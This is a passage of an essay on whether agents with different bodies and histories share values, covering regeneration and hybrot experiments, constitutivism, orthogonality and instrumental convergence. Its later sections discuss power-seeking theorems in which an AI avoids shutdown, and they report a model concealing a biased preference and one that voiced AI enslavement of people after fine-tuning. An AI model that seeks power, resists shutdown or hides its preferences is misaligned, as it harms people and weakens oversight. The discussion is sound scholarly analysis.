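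A new positive result also has problems. In *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria* (Samuel, Hakes and colleagues, 2026), worms that naturally preferred a rough surface learned to prefer a smooth one where they had received sugar. The researchers cut six of them in two, and the worms that regrew from the tails still preferred the smooth surface. A comparison group had received a drug that blocks this learning, so it should have still preferred the rough surface after regrowth. Samuel and colleagues say that it did, but a few lines later they say that it spent more time on the smooth one. If the second statement is right, regrowth alone might change what worms prefer. Even if the memory did survive in the tail, it might be stored in nerves, since the tail keeps the nerve cords that run along the body.

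### Neurons in a dish

The animals discussed so far kept most of their cells in one living body, but the neurons that control a hybrot, or hybrid robot, have been removed from theirs. In 2001 Thomas DeMarse, Steve Potter and colleagues grew rat brain cells on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simulated animal. A computer translated the cells' firing patterns into movements, then stimulated the cells according to what happened to the simulated animal. Potter's group later connected similar cultures to real robots, including a drawing arm in Australia that neurons in the United States controlled over the internet.

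At first, the main achievement was getting the loop running. In 2008 Douglas Bakkum, Zenas Chao and Potter trained a culture of neurons to move its simulated animal in a direction they had chosen. When the animal went the wrong way, the computer delivered patterned pulses, increasingly choosing patterns that had been followed by better movement. The neurons changed, but the computer did much of the work of finding out how to change them.

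In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong and called the system DishBrain. Electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the balance of activity between regions of the culture moved the paddle. The neurons received a short, regular burst of pulses after a hit and four seconds of irregular pulses after a miss. Rallies grew somewhat longer over 20-minute sessions, but not when the researchers withheld the feedback or replaced it with silence.

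Kagan and colleagues explained this by proposing that networks of neurons change in ways that make their input more predictable. They wrote in their title that the neurons "exhibit sentience", which they defined as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Fuat Balci and other researchers objected that most people take "sentience" to mean the ability to feel, and that the experiment gave no evidence of feeling. Rouleau and Levin cite the dispute as an example of gatekeeping, arguing that Kagan's group had defined its terms in line with those used for animals. But if the definition requires only adaptive responses, we can't tell from the result whether the culture feels anything. The controls support a claim about learning, which can be made without calling the neurons sentient.

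Later systems have also improved at tasks. In 2025 Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and colleagues reported that neuron cultures improved at Pong more than three standard learning programs did given the same small amount of play. Many of these researchers work for Cortical Labs, which began selling a computer containing human neurons that year. In 2026 Ash Robbins and colleagues used organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from mouse stem cells, to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. The organoids reached the required standard in about 46% of cycles when a program chose training pulses based on past results, compared with 4.5% when the pulses were random. The improvement didn't last through a 45-minute break.

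| System | What counted as success | Who set it | What followed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated animal (2008) | Moving in a given direction | The experimenters | Patterned pulses |
| DishBrain (2022) | Hitting the ball | The experimenters | Irregular pulses |
| Organoid and pole (2026) | Keeping the pole up | The experimenters | Training pulses |

If Kagan is right, the DishBrain neurons also had a tendency of their own, towards predictable input, and his team designed the game so that hitting the ball produced such input. That tendency isn't yet a goal in the control sense. One could test for such a goal by swapping the paddle's up and down controls partway through a session and seeing whether the hit rate recovered. A recovery would show that the system corrects for disturbance, though people would still have decided that the ball mattered.

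### Frog skin that swims

Biobots have no history in their present form. In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Blackiston, Levin and Josh Bongard made the first xenobots from the skin and heart muscle cells of frog embryos, using shapes from a computer search. The beating muscle cells moved them along. A simpler kind followed in 2021, made from embryonic skin tissue that rounds up into a ball, grows cilia (tiny beating hairs) and swims. If someone cuts the ball most of the way through, it closes the wound within minutes.

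The same team then put xenobots in a dish of loose frog cells. The xenobots pushed the cells into piles as they swam, and some of the piles became new swimming xenobots. This usually stopped after a round or two, but C-shaped parents, a design also found by computer search, kept it going for up to four rounds.

In 2023 Gizem Gumuskaya, Levin and colleagues described anthrobots, which grow from single cells of the adult human windpipe and also swim with cilia. When a cluster of anthrobots lay across a scratch in a layer of human neurons, the neurons grew back over the gap beneath it. Nobody designed the anthrobots to do this, and the cause is unknown.

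Natural selection shaped the cells in these bodies, but it can't have shaped the bodies as wholes, because none of their ancestors lived that way. Cilia move fluid over a frog embryo's skin and clear mucus from a human windpipe. When cells of either kind form a small, unattached ball, their beating cilia move the ball instead. The swimming therefore combines an inherited activity with a new shape and new surroundings. This is evidence against the idea that a genome specifies one body and one way of behaving, but it doesn't show that behaviour can arise without an evolutionary past.

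Solé and colleagues describe the behaviour of such constructs as goal-directed. Wound closure fits that description, because the tissue returns to an intact state after damage. On present evidence, piling up cells does not, because a snowplough also makes piles without having a goal. To show that the piles were a goal, researchers would have to scatter them and find that the xenobots rebuilt them more often than random collisions would.

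### People with new senses and new limbs

People can describe what a change of body is like. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues seated blind people in a dental chair with 400 vibrating points in its back. A camera controlled the vibrations, so a bright shape in front of it became a pattern on the skin. With practice, people recognised objects and even faces. Those who moved the camera themselves began to perceive things in front of them instead of feeling a buzz on their backs. When someone zoomed the lens without warning, one user threw up his arms and leaned back, as if something were coming towards his face.

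Such training can change what brain activity feels like. In 2006 Ron Kupers and colleagues trained blind people and blindfolded sighted people with a device that drew patterns on the tongue. When they later stimulated the visual part of the brain with a magnetic pulse, some of the blind participants felt tingling on the tongue. None of the sighted participants did, so the effect seems to require a visual area that has long gone without input from the eyes.

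A device can also give people information they never had. In 2005 Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues asked four people to spend six weeks wearing a belt that always vibrated on the side facing north. Two said their experience of space had changed, while the other two noticed much less.

Extra limbs are easy to start using. Dani Clode's Third Thumb is a robotic digit that straps on beside the little finger, and the wearer moves it by pressing with the toes. When Clode, Tamar Makin and colleagues offered it to 596 visitors at a public exhibition, 98% moved objects with it within the first minute. In an earlier experiment in 2021, 20 people trained with it for five days, while another ten wore a thumb that didn't move. The trained group learned to hold several balls or stir a cup with one hand, and said the thumb came to feel more like part of their body. Brain scans showed that their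 activity patterns for the natural fingers of that hand had become less distinct from one another. This change had faded in the participants who returned a week later.

Using a new limb may adjust how the brain represents the hand, but losing a hand seems to leave much of the brain's old map of it in place. In 2025 Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues reported on three people whom they had scanned before the planned removal of an arm and for up to five years afterwards. When these people tried to move their missing fingers, the patterns of brain activity were remarkably similar to those from before the operation. The group was small, but the researchers could compare each person's scans with their own from before the amputation, which most earlier studies of amputees couldn't do.

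A brain–computer interface turns brain activity into commands without any limb movement. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, used the implant he received from Neuralink in 2024 to play chess and Civilization. His means of action had changed completely, but he wanted to do the sort of thing that people with working hands do. A brain can adapt quickly to some changes in such a device but not others. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues let monkeys move a cursor with activity in the motor cortex, then changed which patterns of activity moved it in which direction. The monkeys adapted within hours if the new rule used combinations of activity that their neurons already produced, but mostly failed if it required new combinations. In later experiments, monkeys learned some new combinations over several days.

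Users disagree about whether an implant is part of them. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy whose implants warned them of coming seizures. One woman said the device had become part of her, and she grieved when she had to have it removed after the company that made it ran out of money. Another found the warnings distressing and felt less in control of herself. Both used the same kind of implant for the same purpose, so we can't predict what a device will mean to its user from its function alone.

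### Survival within a lineage

Learning survives the widest range of changes. Tadpoles learn through an eye on the tail, people learn through the skin of their backs, and cultured neurons change their activity after feedback, though this is much less impressive. Memory survives less reliably. The moths kept an aversion that the fruit flies lost, and the flatworms may have kept only enough to speed up relearning. The animals and people still pursue goals, as does tissue that repairs itself, but people supplied the goals for the neuron cultures.

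When an animal's body changes, different senses alter the world it perceives and different limbs alter its habits. Its preferences can change too, but it can keep a particular dislike even when most of what it seeks is different. A moth that drinks nectar has lost the caterpillar's interest in leaves, although it may still dislike a smell that the caterpillar learned to avoid.

Levin asks what allows a self to persist through such changes, and suggests memory as a good candidate. But he notes that some experiments appear to have moved memories from one animal to another through transplanted brain tissue or molecules. If they did, a memory can outlast the animal that formed it, so finding an old memory in a new body doesn't prove that the same agent is there.

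None of these experiments shows that agents from separate lineages are alike, because each one changed an agent's body but kept its inheritance. The tail-eyed tadpole, for example, still has a frog's brain, which evolved to handle signals from eyes. If a trait survives a change of body, that gives us no reason to think that agents from another lineage will share it.

The experiments are more useful for ruling out features that all agents might share than for confirming them. If a feature disappears when one animal's body changes, we have little reason to expect it in an unrelated being with a different body. The way space feels to a person can change after six weeks of wearing a belt, so it is a poor candidate. Learning remains a good one, but the evidence has to come from lineages that evolved it separately.

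## Do different agents arrive at the same values?

Unrelated agents might come to like and dislike the same things and still not get along, since they may want something that only one of them can have. Kant gives an example in *The Critique of Practical Reason*. Francis I of France is said to have promised Charles V, who ruled Spain and the Holy Roman Empire, that he wanted whatever Charles wanted. Both wanted Milan, and they went to war over it.

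Francis and Charles valued the same kind of thing but wanted different states of the world. Each would have said "I want to rule Milan", but Charles wanted Charles to rule it and Francis wanted Francis to rule it. If both had wanted Milan to be free of plague, they would have wanted the same state of the world. Two shipwrecked sailors who each want to survive also want different things, though both can survive unless the lifeboat has room for only one.

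| | Both can get what they want | Only one can |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of value | Two hikers each want to get home | Two kings each want to rule Milan |
| Different kinds of value | A honeyguide wants wax and a hunter wants honey | A farmer wants a marsh drained and a birdwatcher wants it wet |

We therefore can't tell whether two agents will clash just from learning that they value the same kind of thing. Even agents who want the same state can clash. For example, two neighbours may both want their shared road mended while each wants the other to pay.

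### Values from agency itself

Some philosophers, called constitutivists, think that certain values follow from what makes something an agent. Human nature would be a less secure basis for values because, as the philosopher Walden points out, people can work out what to do without thinking of themselves as social creatures, so they can still ask why they should care about being social.

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gave one of the best-known arguments of this kind in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). It runs roughly as follows:

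1. An agent that can reflect needs a reason before it acts. A tired nurse feels an urge to go home early, and she can ask herself whether to follow it.
2. Her reasons come from descriptions under which she values herself, such as being a nurse or somebody's mother. Korsgaard calls these practical identities.
3. The nurse could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reason to do anything.
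4. She needs some identity because she is a reflective being who can't act without reasons. So in treating any of her identities as a source of reasons, she also values herself as a being of that sort. Korsgaard calls this valuing her own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. The nurse therefore has to value humanity in others as well.

"Humanity" here means the ability to step back from one's impulses and ask whether to act on them, so a Martian or a machine could have it too.

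The argument needs its last step to avoid the problem of the two kings, because agents who each valued only their own humanity would share a kind of value and might still fight. Korsgaard defends the step partly with an example. If somebody calls your name in the street, you can't hear it as mere noise, and you have a reason to stop, even if you decide to walk on. But we can often see that someone has a reason without sharing it. A goalkeeper understands why the striker has reason to shoot to her left, but this gives her no reason to let the ball in.

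The Israeli philosopher David Enoch (2006) raised a more general objection to constitutivism in *Agency, shmagency*. He imagines a being who grants that agents must have certain aims and replies, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is much like an agent but lacks whatever aim the constitutivist says all agents have. The rules of chess bind only people who have some reason to play chess, and Enoch thinks the rules of agency likewise bind only those who have some reason to be agents.

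Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, answers that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity falls under it, since playing chess, giving up chess and taking up the violin are all things that agents do. Second, agency can't be assessed from outside. A chess player can put the board away while she wonders whether to go on playing, but wondering whether to go on being an agent involves weighing reasons, which is itself something agents do. Even a person who decides to take a sleeping pill acts as an agent until the pill works. So a shmagent who asks for a reason to be an agent is already acting as one.

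This reply protects only part of the constitutivist's case. Ferrero uses "agency" to mean the ability to act on reasons and to ask for and give them, and he doesn't try to derive any particular values from it. Korsgaard's argument seems to need something richer. A critic can accept that nobody in an argument escapes agency in Ferrero's sense and still ask why anybody should be an agent in the richer sense. The philosopher Leffler also argues that a revised version of the shmagency objection survives the standard reply. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. That seems right as far as it goes, since people can have reasons to eat without having had a reason to become creatures that need food.

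For relations between unlike beings, whether shmagents exist matters more than whether one could win the argument. Ferrero accepts that there can be beings indifferent to agency in his sense, and denies only that they could coherently argue about it. A flatworm that regrows its head brings about some states rather than others without asking for reasons, and a very capable machine might do the same. So if Korsgaard is right, all beings who reason with each other share the values she defends, but not all agents do.

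### Coherent eccentrics

The American philosopher Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that an agent's reasons depend on its own point of view, but she thinks that no particular value follows from having one. In a 2009 article, she defends the possibility of "ideally coherent eccentrics", who reason without mistakes and have consistent values that strike us as absurd. Most of her examples come from other philosophers. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly consistent Caligula who aims to make other people suffer. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday.

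Such cases are harder to describe than they look, because before we call a strange value coherent, we have to say how someone would live with it from one day to the next. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, discusses Street's treatment of Parfit's man. Suppose he is indifferent only to pain on *future* Tuesdays, and at midnight on Monday he begins to dread the operation he has arranged. Street points out that he is then at war with himself, since his earlier self has to plot to make sure his Tuesday self goes through with it. This resembles a conflict between two people more than one coherent set of values.

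The grass counter and Caligula don't have this trouble. Korsgaard would say that Caligula is still inconsistent, because valuing anything commits him to valuing his victims' humanity. Street replies that the argument goes wrong when the nurse sets all her values aside and asks why she should value anything. She then has no standard for answering, just as nobody could say how long a table is without a unit of length. She can criticise one of her values only by relying on others, and Caligula's other values may all support his cruelty.

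No one has met a perfectly coherent Caligula, and Street's argument shows at most that one could exist. She gave a further reason in 2006 to expect strange values in beings with other histories. If we had evolved to live more like social insects, she argued, we might care enormously about the community and hardly at all about our own lives. Charles Darwin suggested that if people grew up in the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, so even an evolved animal needn't put its own survival first.

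If Street is right, common inheritance could explain most of what people agree on, such as the badness of pain and the importance of children. But her argument leaves room for agreement about means, since agents with different goals may need some of the same things to pursue them. Even someone who wants to count blades of grass needs good eyesight, free time and a way to protect the lawn.

### Goals from circumstances

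In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A machine could be brilliant and want only to make paperclips. One small qualification is that an agent can't want what it can't represent, so a tick can't want lower inflation. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals a particular way of building or training a machine is likely to produce.

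Nick Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar means, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. These means include staying in existence, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. For example, an agent that makes paperclips and one that counts blades of grass can both get more done if they continue to exist.

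Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of part of this. Suppose a robot in a corridor can turn left into a room where it will be switched off permanently, or right into a hall, from which it can go to a library or a greenhouse and stay there. We don't know what it values, so we consider all six ways of ranking the three endings. Being switched off ranks first in two of them, so turning right is best in the other four. If the hall led to 99 rooms instead of two, being switched off would rank first in only one ranking in a hundred.

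The theorem covers far more complicated settings. Suppose we score the possible states in any way, then shuffle those scores among the states in every possible way. If the endings on the right include a matching copy of those on the left, at least as many shuffles favour going right as favour going left, because any scoring that favours the left has a partner, with the scores swapped, that favours the right. If the right also has something extra worth reaching, more shuffles favour going right than left. Turner and colleagues call going right in such cases seeking power, and define power as how well an agent could do on average across many goals. For example, if the score of each ending is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that can reach only one ending can expect a score of 1/2, and a robot that can choose between two can expect 2/3.

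The result applies to the video game Pac-Man when the maze and ghosts stay the same but the scoring can be anything. Under most scorings, a player who wants the highest long-run average score should avoid dying immediately, even though most of these scorings are nothing like the real one.

Their proof covers only perfect players in finite environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to many imperfect ways of deciding, as long as changing the agent's parameters could redirect it towards different outcomes. Counting shuffles still doesn't give the probability that an agent will seek power, because engineers don't choose goals by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they don't yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power will take it away from others.

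The count also depends on how we divide up the endings. If the robot could choose which day of the week someone switched it off, and might care which day it was, seven of the nine endings would lie to the left, and most orders of preference would favour going left.

### Gallow's objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are random. Each possible outcome is as likely to appeal to her as any other, and we can't predict how much she likes one outcome from how much she likes another.

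Gallow first separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their projects, but few try to get it, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve her mind would just delay the delivery.

When Sia makes a single choice between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. With more options or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

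- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose Sia can have one outcome for certain, another for certain, or a coin toss between two more. The appeal of the coin toss is an average, and averages are less often extreme. It is therefore less likely to be her favourite, and also less likely to be what she likes least.
- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose that if Sia changes her desires she will choose tea, and that if she keeps them she can choose tea or coffee. She may also care about the change itself, which makes three outcomes. Any of them could equally well be her favourite, and two of the three require her to keep her desires.
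- **Having more choices later.** A path that leads to many outcomes is more likely to include her favourite than a path that leads to one.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. A tendency to favour options that lead to more choices can even work against survival. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she faces the same decision. Playing leads to more choices, so random desires will more often favour it, other things being equal.

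This fits the example of the robot in the corridor better than it first seems to. Gallow would agree that the robot with two rooms on the right is more likely to go right, but only because going right offers more choices, not because it lets the robot avoid being switched off. If the extra choices were on the left, the robot would be more likely to go left.

Even if these biases are real, every particular act can still be unlikely. Gallow notes that someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

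Of the items on Bostrom's list, keeping one's goals holds up best, but even that is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so can't be failing to take the means to it. The argument is ingenious but hard to accept in some cases. Suppose a woman who wants above all to finish her novel takes a pill that she knows will end her interest in writing. When she swallows the pill, she still has the goal and seems to be failing it.

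### What shared means would provide

Suppose Bostrom is right, and two agents with no final goals in common both want energy, materials and survival. Each could then predict a good deal about the other, for example that it will guard its power supply. Each would also have something to offer or threaten, so the two could bargain.

But this is how the kings agreed about Milan, which each wanted for himself. Energy that one agent uses isn't available to the other, so convergence on means could easily make conflict more likely. The effect would depend on the means. Two travellers can use the same map of a safe route, whatever each plans to do on arrival. Agents that want knowledge therefore have more to share than agents that want fuel, unless the knowledge would help one of them defeat the other.

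Knowing that two agents want the same means also doesn't tell us how much either cares about the other's ends. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare powerful AI systems to states, which seek power without necessarily destroying all their competitors, because a state may care at least a little about people elsewhere. A little concern may be enough to prevent a massacre when sparing the other side requires little sacrifice, but the instrumental convergence thesis gives no reason to expect that concern.

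### What language models prefer

Language models let researchers ask many artificial agents what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included getting a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. For each pair, the models had to say which outcome they would prefer by answering only "A" or "B".

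The researchers then looked for a set of scores that would explain each model's choices. They gave every outcome an average score and a variance, which measures how much the score fluctuates, and chose these numbers to fit the answers. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((average of x − average of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If a parrot averages 2 and a kettle averages 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

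Such scores better predicted the choices of more capable models, which also made more consistent choices. A model is inconsistent if it chooses a parrot over a kettle, the kettle over a bicycle, and the bicycle over the parrot. Random choices would produce this kind of cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. When they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

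More capable models also had more similar scores. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. Some of the shared tendencies are also found in people. For example, the models discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gradually. Other tendencies are unwelcome. OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices that implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

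That last point makes it unclear which answer, if either, expresses the model's values. A model that must choose between A and B can't say that two lives matter equally. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent. This is a reasonable way to cancel out the effect of order, but the final scores don't show how large that effect was.

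Other researchers have found that models' answers depend a good deal on how questions are asked. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues reported that models answered a political questionnaire differently when they didn't have to pick one of its options, and that small changes in wording could change their answers. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell varied the format of questions about cultural values and found the models' apparent values very unstable. Jared Moore and colleagues, however, found in 2024 that large models gave fairly consistent answers when a question was reworded or translated, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia.

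A model whose choices change with the wording of a question may still have values, because people's choices change too. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When told that the cautious programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% chose it when told that 400 people would die. We still think that these people valued human life, partly because they act on that value in many other settings. A model's few thousand answers of "A" or "B" are much weaker evidence of its values. A better test would be to give the model real tasks in which acting on its supposed preference meant giving up something else, and see whether it made the same choice.

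The growing similarity between models may also be partly an effect of measurement. Suppose two models have the same underlying preferences but answer unreliably, so that each one's measured scores correlate at 0.7 with those preferences. If their errors are independent, the two sets of scores will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If both models become more reliable, so that each one's scores correlate at 0.9 with its preferences, the correlation between the two sets rises to 0.81 even though neither model's preferences have changed. More capable models did answer more consistently, so this could explain some of the convergence in *Utility Engineering*.

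### Inherited values

Any real convergence among the models is weak evidence that unrelated agents would agree, because the models share much of their training text. Companies also trained most of them to be helpful and inoffensive, often by similar methods. If the models value honesty or dislike cruelty, the obvious explanation is that people expressed those values in the training text and companies rewarded the models for showing them.

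Human writing expresses cruel values as well as kind ones, so later training has a large influence on which of them a model expresses. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes said that AI should enslave people, although nothing in the examples was about this. A little extra training on an unrelated task can therefore remove much of a model's apparent likeness to human values. Human text gives a model something closer to a range of possible characters than a settled set of values.

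There is much less evidence about the values of artificial agents that never learned from human writing, and it concerns the means they use to reach their goals. Yuri Burda and colleagues trained programs to play video games by rewarding them not for points but only for reaching situations they predicted badly, a simple kind of curiosity. In many games the programs learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to an opening scene they could already predict. Nobody had told them to survive, and they hadn't read that survival matters, so this is a real case of instrumental convergence. But it is a small one, because the games' designers had made staying alive the way to see something new.

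So the values of language models probably resemble people's almost entirely because the models learned from people and from what people have made. This resemblance gives us no reason to expect honesty in a being that learned from neither.

### How much difference a relation can tolerate

One agent can steer another however much their values differ. A farmer can draw deer away from her wheat with a block of salt, and she needs to know only that they want salt. People usually steer others because the two sides want different things.

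Communication depends on what each side wants the message to bring about, not on how alike their values are overall. A grass counter has no reason to mislead a farmer about rain. Charles and Francis had much more in common than those two, but neither could believe the other about troops near Milan. They might have believed each other about a storm that threatened both their fleets. Even a small difference in what the two sides want on the matter being discussed can make a message vaguer, as the fire warden's bias did.

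Cooperation requires at least one outcome that both sides prefer to what they would get separately. The grass counter and a groundsman can look after a lawn together for years, although one loves counting and the other loves cricket. It is much harder to accommodate someone who values the other side's loss. If Caligula wants his neighbour to suffer, anything that helps the neighbour is a loss for Caligula, so the two have little to bargain over. Strange values like the grass counter's may therefore be easier to live with than familiar ones like envy.

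Concern for others makes cooperation more likely, because an agent whose goals come to include relieving another's troubles has its own reason to help. But it doesn't guarantee agreement, since even two parents who both love a child can fight bitterly over where the child should live.

A mutual relationship can survive differences in taste, religion and ambition, and even directly opposed wishes. Two friends playing chess each want the other to lose, but both care more about playing fairly than about winning. But a mutual relationship can't survive a difference over whether the other's claims count at all. On Darwall's account, those claims are reasons in their own right. Charles and Francis each treated the other's claim to Milan as an obstacle. Charles captured Francis in battle in 1525 and made him promise to give up the city. Once he was free, Francis withdrew the promise, saying with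 some justification that he had made it under duress.

If Korsgaard is right, any being that can give and ask for reasons is committed to taking others' claims on it seriously, even if it often fails to. Street's view implies instead that some beings will understand such a claim perfectly and have no reason of their own to care about it. Conversation alone might not reveal which kind we had met, because both could say the right things. We would learn more from seeing what the being did when honouring a claim meant giving up something it wanted.
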